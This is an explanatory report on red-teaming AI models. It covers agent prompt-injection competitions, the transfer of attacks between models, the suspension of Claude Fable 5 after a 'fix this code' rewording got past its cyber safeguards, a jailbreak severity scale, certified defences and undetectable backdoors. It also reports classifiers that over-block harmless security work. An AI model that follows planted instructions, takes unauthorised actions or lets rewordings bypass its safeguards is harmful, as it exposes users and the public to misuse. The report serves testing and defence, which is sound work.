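The largest experiments on transfer come from public competitions run by the company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records system. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed in every setting.

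The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Most models, including two that had not been in the competition, broke their rules in nearly every setting within ten to 100 attempts. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also worked widely on the weaker ones.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor with 13 models, 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. Participants had to hide instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most settings, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

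The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The results were very lopsided.

| Model the attacks had originally broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12% or more |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

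Attacks often fail when repeated on the model they first broke (first row), so the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked about as reliably on some other models as on Opus itself.

If a developer had tested Opus only with attacks found on Qwen, none would have worked, and the developer might have reported no failures. Yet participants who attacked Opus directly broke it in 13 of 37 settings. Old attacks can reveal that a model is weak, but their failure is poor evidence of robustness if they were found on weaker models. A tester who wants to learn about many models efficiently should spend most of the effort on the most robust one, then try whatever works on the rest.

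The pattern may be less general than it looks in the table. Only 44 attacks in the rerun had originally succeeded against Opus, and they came from the minority of settings in which somebody had broken it. If those settings were easier to attack on every model, the attacks would appear to transfer better than they do. Participants could also switch between models and adapt an attack that had worked on another.

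One participant's template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. Before that person found it, all nine models could have passed the same test despite sharing this weakness. Clean results on several models are therefore not independent evidence when the same people attack all of them with the same methods. If a business keeps a second model as a backup, an attack that works on the first may also work on the second.

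Attackers in the competition also showed no sign of running out of successes. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. However, participants could reuse one idea many times, so these counts do not measure how many distinct flaws they found.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, although the two had similar scores on a difficult science exam. Models from the same developer had more similar attack success rates.

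### New versions of the same model

A new version of a model can be safer in one domain and no safer in another. FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided attacks, described in the previous section, included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found a comparable or greater number of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. A single score for each version would have hidden the improvement in biology.

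The improvement is probably real. If biology jailbreaks were still as common as ten in 500, the chance of finding none would be about one in 25,000, although the attacks share building blocks, which makes them less independent than this calculation assumes. Grok 4.5 may still have biology jailbreaks. By the rule of three, up to three in every 500 similar attacks could work, even before allowing for successes that the judges missed.

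Timm and colleagues also compared the success rates of attacks with and without a given building block. Some blocks raised the rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some. A block that fails in chemistry may therefore still be worth testing in cyberattacks. Jailbreaks from the random search mostly worked in a single domain, but many expert-guided ones worked in three or more. Even the broadly effective blocks did not produce a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits the competition's finding that attacks on weaker models seldom work on stronger ones.

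An upgrade can improve one safeguard and weaken another. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because participants had developed some of the attacks on the older model and none on the newer one. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. GPT and Claude models had improved and now almost never complied, while Gemini had got worse with version 3 Pro.

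Developers also change a model without renaming it. After FAR.AI told Google about an earlier round of the persuasion tests, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro then in service made far fewer attempts to persuade, according to the group's update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Davies says his team at AISI found attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, and worked with the developers to fix the vulnerabilities. A test report should therefore give dates as well as the model's name, and list results from before and after each fix separately.

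### The same model in a different deployment

Even if the model stays exactly the same, a customer can open new routes to it.

#### Tools and outside material

An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from people other than its user. In the 2025 competition, direct requests from the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own type of attack and setting, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap. Still, a clean result in a chat window does not cover an agent with access to email. This limit applies to FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because Timm and colleagues sent messages directly to the models and gave them no tools.

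The right to execute code also lets a successful attack do more harm, because it can change files instead of just producing text. In the 2026 competition, attacks had a lower success rate against coding agents (2.5%) than against the other two kinds of agent. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding examples, taken from authentic sessions, may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, the same agent might resist attacks less well on an unusual project.

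#### Images, audio and control of a screen

Across all models, attacks on agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse movements succeeded less often than attacks on agents that call tools through text (3.1% against 4.8%). The order was reversed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% for screen control against 8.9% for text tools) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). A customer who relied on the average would have misjudged which kind of agent was more vulnerable for either model. Neither competition tested attacks through audio.

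#### Settings, standing instructions and long conversations

Many services let the customer choose how long a model reasons before it answers. In the 2026 rerun, attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning switched on and 35% with it off. Reasoning may help more than this suggests, because participants had attacked only the reasoning version. But in the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. FAR.AI mostly tested models at high reasoning settings, so attacks may succeed more often than it found when a customer chooses a lower setting to save money.

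Businesses also write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In the 2025 competition, attackers who imitated or overrode these instructions succeeded against every model. Each business writes its own rules and exceptions, so an attack that fails against one company's assistant may succeed against another's, even if both use the same model.

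Attackers can do more when they have access to the conversation history. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues described earlier, placing many examples of compliant answers before each request made the attack far quicker. A test with short prompts would not have shown this. The 2026 competition allowed only one planted message per attempt, so it did not measure what an attacker could do by adapting over several turns.

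#### Fine-tuning and released weights

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on one's own examples, can weaken the model's refusals even if the examples are harmless. When Angell and colleagues trained their imitators, they added 5,120 examples of refusals to prevent this. The developer cannot know in advance what each customer will train on, so its test covers only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

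If a developer releases a model's weights, meaning its internal parameters, anyone can run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Users can also remove the refusal training, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attacking models. A test of the hosted service is therefore almost no evidence of what someone with the weights could get the model to do. The developer also cannot add a safeguard to copies already downloaded.

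#### Classifier updates

A better classifier can make a model safer without any change to the model, as the falling rate of serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounties suggests. Anthropic also added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 after its release. Such an update makes earlier results for successful attacks out of date. Attacks that failed need retesting too, because the update can introduce errors that might let them through.

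### What to retest after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be very expensive. The evidence above supports a more selective approach.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Classifier update | Attacks that the old classifier blocked or missed, new attacks designed for the new one, and harmless requests |
| New system prompt or reasoning setting | Attempts to override the instructions, and known attacks at the lowest setting on offer |
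| Longer conversations | Attacks spread over many turns, and prompts that fill the available length |
| New tool or source of data | Instructions planted in everything the agent can now read, and every harmful action it can now take |
| Image or audio input | Harmful requests in the new medium, and attacks that combine it with text |
| New version or fine-tuning | Every domain separately, and the model together with its classifiers |
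| Released weights | What the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and filters |

The cheapest first step in testing a changed system is to rerun attacks that worked before. Each one needs several attempts, because an attack that works half the time will still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. If an old attack succeeds, the developer has found a problem. If all of them fail, people still need to look for new attacks, because testers found the old ones by looking for weaknesses in a different system.

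## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after thousands of hours of testing

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after testers had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 12, the US government restricted access to the model because of a bypass that used the words "fix this code", and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. Users regained access on July 1, with a stricter classifier in place.

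### Where Anthropic drew the line

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations because it is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Safeguards are supposed to keep Fable 5's users from accessing those abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this happens in less than 5% of sessions.

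In July, Anthropic described the four categories into which the classifiers sort requests about computer security.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
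| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin is useful in this field because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair the software or attack it. It is also hard to know beforehand whether only Fable 5 could find the flaw.

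The safeguards burdened ordinary users. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, an IBM security researcher complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post, and another specialist said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers intervened in 5% of all sessions, at least 499 of every 500 interventions would affect harmless users.

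### What testers found before the release

Anthropic's total of thousands of hours of testing includes work by the US government, AISI, private companies and its own staff. SC Media lists several of the tests described in the model's system card.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on specific tasks |
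| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| AISI | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to tasks with several steps |

10a Labs and Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with Fable 5's safeguards, and Trajectory Labs had an earlier version of those safeguards. Their results therefore apply more to the classifiers than to the finished product. The public bounty averaged 100 attempts an hour, which suggests that participants automated much of the work.

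Within a few hours of testing the version that Anthropic released, AISI had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, but it did not get the model to complete a long malicious task. AISI warned that the testing window was short, that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks, and that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were. Anthropic described AISI's result as progress towards a universal jailbreak, though it might already have counted as a universal jailbreak under a definition that required only answers to single questions.

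Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task and could go back a step whenever the model blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones, but it also shows that a patient attacker could sometimes get past the new ones on simple tasks.

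### A disputed jailbreak at launch

Soon after the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he used several AI agents to write the prompts.

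Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The answers from another model may have come from Opus 4.8, the fallback that often responds when a user reaches a restricted subject. Anthropic added that he had persuaded the model to drop its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

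Whether this was a jailbreak depends on the definition. If it is enough to get any answer the model first declined to give, he probably had one. Anthropic counts only answers that give real help with something dangerous, and it judged for itself whether the screenshots met that standard.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had meanwhile found another way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

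Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. US export law treats giving a technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the country, so the ban covered some Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody.

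### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on social media the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly.

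Officials had asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a White House official said they therefore felt they had "proof". It also reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

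Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the directive, because the law did not require such a review for a letter of this kind (S&P Global, 2026).

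These statements, as reported, contain almost no technical detail. The concern may also have extended beyond the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to fears that an organization in China had gained access to Mythos. If that connection is right, part of the motive had little to do with how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

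The worry about the jailbreak is still understandable. Only the safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking capabilities from the public, and changing a few words had been enough to bypass one of them. Officials could not know how well the same trick would work on harder targets, and each day of delay would have given more people a chance to try it.

### Anthropic's case and the people who checked it

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities it revealed were minor and already known. It later found in tests that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's June 12 statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could also write code to exploit that vulnerability, including the much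 less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

The main outside check came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped create Microsoft's first bug bounties. Anthropic gave her the Amazon paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. They turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several further steps, some of them done by hand.

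Test scripts often work by trying to trigger the flaw, so those that Moussouris describes may overlap with the exploit code that Anthropic mentions. She considers the exercise ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. But Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws when the researchers asked directly, and a repair reveals where the flaw was, so the rewording did get past a safeguard, even if the safeguard was stricter than it needed to be. Kahn (2026) also notes in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the repairs to spot vulnerabilities.

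Moussouris is independent in some ways. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, and Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years arguing that export controls on security tools harm defenders. She also believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledges that they had not read the paper. Their signatures are evidence that defenders valued the model, but not of what the Amazon researchers had found.

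Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker nothing new. But weaker and stronger models can both find simple vulnerabilities, so the comparison doesn't show whether "fix this code" would also have led Fable 5 to reveal vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-level model can find.

The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment that would settle the dispute. It would use real software with an unpatched vulnerability that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the vulnerability was would attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and others would try with the weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 did clearly better, the government's concern would be justified. If all of them failed, the result would support Anthropic's claim much more strongly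 than its tests on easy examples can.

### A narrow jailbreak and a test for universal ones

The Amazon report did not contradict the testers' main result, and on June 30 Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The government acted on a different finding, that a user could get one kind of help the classifiers were supposed to block. Thousands more hours of searching for universal jailbreaks would not have addressed the government's concern.

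This bypass may be missing from the results because of how testers counted successes. A bounty hunter who got Fable 5 to repair a faulty file would probably not have considered it a jailbreak or reported it. A contest for dangerous answers is likely to miss the most innocent-looking requests, but these matter if the developer has promised to block the information they reveal.

Testers had also found narrow jailbreaks before the release, including two in the public bounty and AISI's jailbreak for single questions. AISI's jailbreak appears more useful to an attacker than a request for repairs, since it also covered exploitation. Anthropic released the model anyway and relied partly on monitoring to catch such attacks. It keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to support that monitoring.

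In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. That is plausible if such a rule applied to every model, because testers find narrow jailbreaks in practically all of them. But an administration official told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos or above counted as national security threats. A rule limited to those models would not affect most of the industry, though it could still block the release of the most capable models indefinitely.

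The two sides had not agreed on how serious a narrow jailbreak must be before a developer has to withdraw a model. A tester's report of two task-specific jailbreaks could therefore support either releasing the model or keeping it off the market.

### The new classifier

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

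Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers it lets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because a user who keeps repeating a request may well get past a 99% block eventually. The figure covers only the technique in the report. A reworded version of "fix this code" would need its own test, since Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk.

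Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. An attacker would probably get much the same help as before on the examples in the Amazon report. The new classifier makes much difference only if the technique could have exposed vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss, and the published tests did not show that it could.

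Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but its announcement doesn't say how much more often. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block this behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that these requests are "the daily work of defense". She adds that most organizations that need such help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign models or ones with downloadable weights.

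According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This account comes from the company being assessed, but if it is accurate, the center's technical judgement of the old safeguards fits poorly with the decision to suspend the model.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

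To give developers and governments a common way to judge such findings, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A rater scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that people already have?
- **Breadth:** On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** How little effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
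- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The rater adds the scores to get one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and record CJS-0.

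Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool used by many Java programs. It let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a short string of text. If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would score high for capability gain. If it worked only for that vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. Raters could still raise the level, because the rules allow this for a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

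If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the jailbreak adds no capability and rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the available alternatives have changed. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack.

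If weaker models produced the same results, as Anthropic's evidence indicates, the Amazon bypass would also rate CJS-0. It would otherwise score high for discoverability, because newspapers have printed the prompt. The government's position implies that the capability gain was above zero, so the other three scores would also count. A small disagreement about what weaker models can do could therefore change the rating a lot. Applying the scale in June would not have resolved the dispute, but it would have pointed both sides to an experiment like Zvi's.

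Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools means that the same dangerous answer gets a lower rating as other companies release more capable models, even if it does as much damage as before. If every developer compares its model with its competitors' models, each could correctly report little added risk while the tools available to attackers steadily improved.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a similar scale for software flaws. The research found that choosing which flaws to repair by score alone worked no better than choosing at random, partly because the score ignored whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. The paper argues that the jailbreak scale needs to account for what the model can reach, since the same technique is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a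 customer service chatbot. It also questions whether the public will trust ratings from a system run by the companies being rated, and suggests handing the system to an independent standards body.

### Later tests and looser limits

In July, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme that invites researchers to report potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, whether universal or narrow. The programme could therefore reveal narrow bypasses that the earlier contests missed. FAR.AI's tests that month, which used only attacks written in advance, found no universal jailbreak either.

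Anthropic has since narrowed some of the limits. In August, it adjusted the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). On September 1, it released a successor, Fable 5.1, with further changes to its safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but the model will let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months earlier, Fable 5 had refused to let Amazon's researchers do this, and their way around the refusal had led to its suspension.

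## What a certificate of safety can claim

Anthropic and the US government had not agreed beforehand on what the tests of Fable 5 needed to show. A certificate can settle that in advance by stating a specific claim and the conditions under which it holds. The strongest certificates are mathematical proofs, which cover every attack of a certain kind, including attacks nobody has thought of. So far, these proofs cover only narrow kinds of attack.

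### Proofs for small changes to an image

Researchers developed many of these proofs for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact guarantee for a method that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise of strength σ to every pixel.
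2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer as the output.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If p is above one half, certify that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the output.

When p is the only information used, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on a scale of 255.

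The proof works because changing the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds of copies overlap heavily, so the classifier must give mostly the same answers. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that fits the counts. For that classifier, a change of size r lowers the probability of the original answer from p to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − r/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 lowers it from 99% to 91%, a change of size 1 lowers it to 63%, and a change of size R lowers it to 50%.

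The guarantee takes a lot of computation and covers fewer images at larger radii. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, but only 12% with a radius of at least 3. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same answer, the certified radius would be only about 3.8σ, because a finite sample with no failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

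Each certificate covers one image and its close neighbours. A different photograph of the same cat needs its own.

### Erasing what an attacker added

Prompts need another approach, since an attacker has no reason to keep changes to a prompt small or hard to notice. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a method for attacks that add text to a harmful request, such as the gibberish strings of Zou and colleagues. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the prompt.

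Suppose the filter flags a bomb-making request, and an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of it. With d set to 20, the fifteenth shortened version is the original request, so the filter flags it. This holds whichever tokens the attacker chooses, so the proof covers every addition of up to 20 tokens without testing any of them.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. They tested DistilBERT on only 120 harmful requests, so by the rule of three it could miss up to 2.5% of similar ones.

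Attackers can also insert text in the middle of a request or scatter single tokens through it. The same proof works, but the program has to check many more versions of the request. The figures below show how many for a prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20 erased tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,810 |
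| Anywhere, one at a time | about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

In tests of the scattered case, the smaller filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of flagging a safe text, 1,810 checks would block 84% of safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues largely avoided this by training the smaller filter on shortened versions of safe prompts. It passed 98% of safe prompts when it covered blocks of up to 30 tokens.

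The guarantee does not cover reworded requests. The proof requires that erasing the right tokens leave the original request, word for word. If an attacker asks for the same thing in different words, no shortened version of the prompt matches a request that the filter is known to flag. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request to future work. The method also would not have helped with "fix this code", which contains no harmful request to uncover.

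### Certificates since 2025

Later certificates cover more kinds of change, but each holds only for a limited attacker or under an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks weaken gradually, and replaced the assumption with a probability that the attack fails, estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but it makes the certificate partly a forecast, because a new attack might withstand character changes better than the known ones.

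*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to Llama 3 by randomly removing parts of the user's text while keeping the structural parts of the prompt fixed. The certificate covers attacks that change at most a certain number of tokens. In experiments, the method cut the success rate of one class of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% rate is an ordinary test result rather than part of the proof, which does not cover a paraphrase that replaces most of the words.

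Safety is even harder to certify over a whole conversation. If a proof guarantees a 95% chance of a safe answer on each turn, multiplying those guarantees gives only a 60% chance that every answer is safe over ten turns, and 8% over 50. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) adds a second kind of bound to slow this decline, but still covers only attackers whose changes stay below a fixed size.

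### Searching every likely answer to one prompt

Erase-and-check covers many prompts but certifies only the filter's verdict. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask which harmful answers a model could give to a single prompt. They define a "jailbreak oracle" as a procedure that takes a model, a prompt, the settings for random word choice, a judge and a probability threshold. It either produces a harmful answer whose probability is above the threshold or reports that none exists.

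If the model chooses among ten tokens at every step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible answers of 20 tokens, so the search has to be selective. The researchers' program, BOA, first samples ten answers in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible continuations, starting with the branches that a judging model scores as most promising. It drops any branch whose probability falls below the threshold.

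BOA searched eight open models for harmful answers to 128 harmful prompts, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found harmful answers to 24% of the prompts, compared with 12% for plain sampling with the same amount of processing. It ran out of time on another 70%, which leaves eight prompts for which it finished and found nothing. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it finished and found nothing for 58 prompts.

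Even a finished search can rule out only individual harmful answers whose probability is above the threshold. That threshold was one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical answer, which Lin and colleagues describe as a jailbreak that might appear once in 10,000 answers. But it applies to each exact wording, and any exact wording of a long answer is extremely unlikely. A model could have a huge number of harmful answers that each fall below the threshold but together appear quite often. Bounding how often they appear in total would require adding up their probabilities, as Angell and colleagues try to do with importance sampling.

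The result also depends on the settings. When the researchers made Llama 3.1 8B choose among a fixed number of tokens at each step, BOA found harmful answers to more than 90% of the prompts. For thirty prompts, the search found no harmful answers under the default settings but did find them under any of the alternatives. One defence held up well. A model whose developers had trained it to withstand disturbances of its internal activity gave no harmful answers under its default settings and gave them to only 2.3% of prompts under the harsher ones.

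Lin and colleagues call BOA a tool for falsification rather than verification. It can show that a prompt is dangerous, but rarely that one is safe.

### What a malicious trainer could hide

Better methods may extend what these certificates cover, but three theoretical papers argue that no efficient method can provide certain guarantees. Each paper's argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for a particular product.

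*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it reverse any decision by slightly altering the application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the altered digits contain a valid signature. Someone without the key who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which its output differs from that of a model without the backdoor.

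That construction works for any classifier. In a second construction, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that start it. This hides the backdoor from people who can inspect the model's parameters and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that only for certain simple networks. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

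Suppose a training method produces a classifier that no small change to an input can fool. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there is a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the first, even though a small change to any input can fool it. The second classifier will therefore almost always pass any efficient test that the first one passes.

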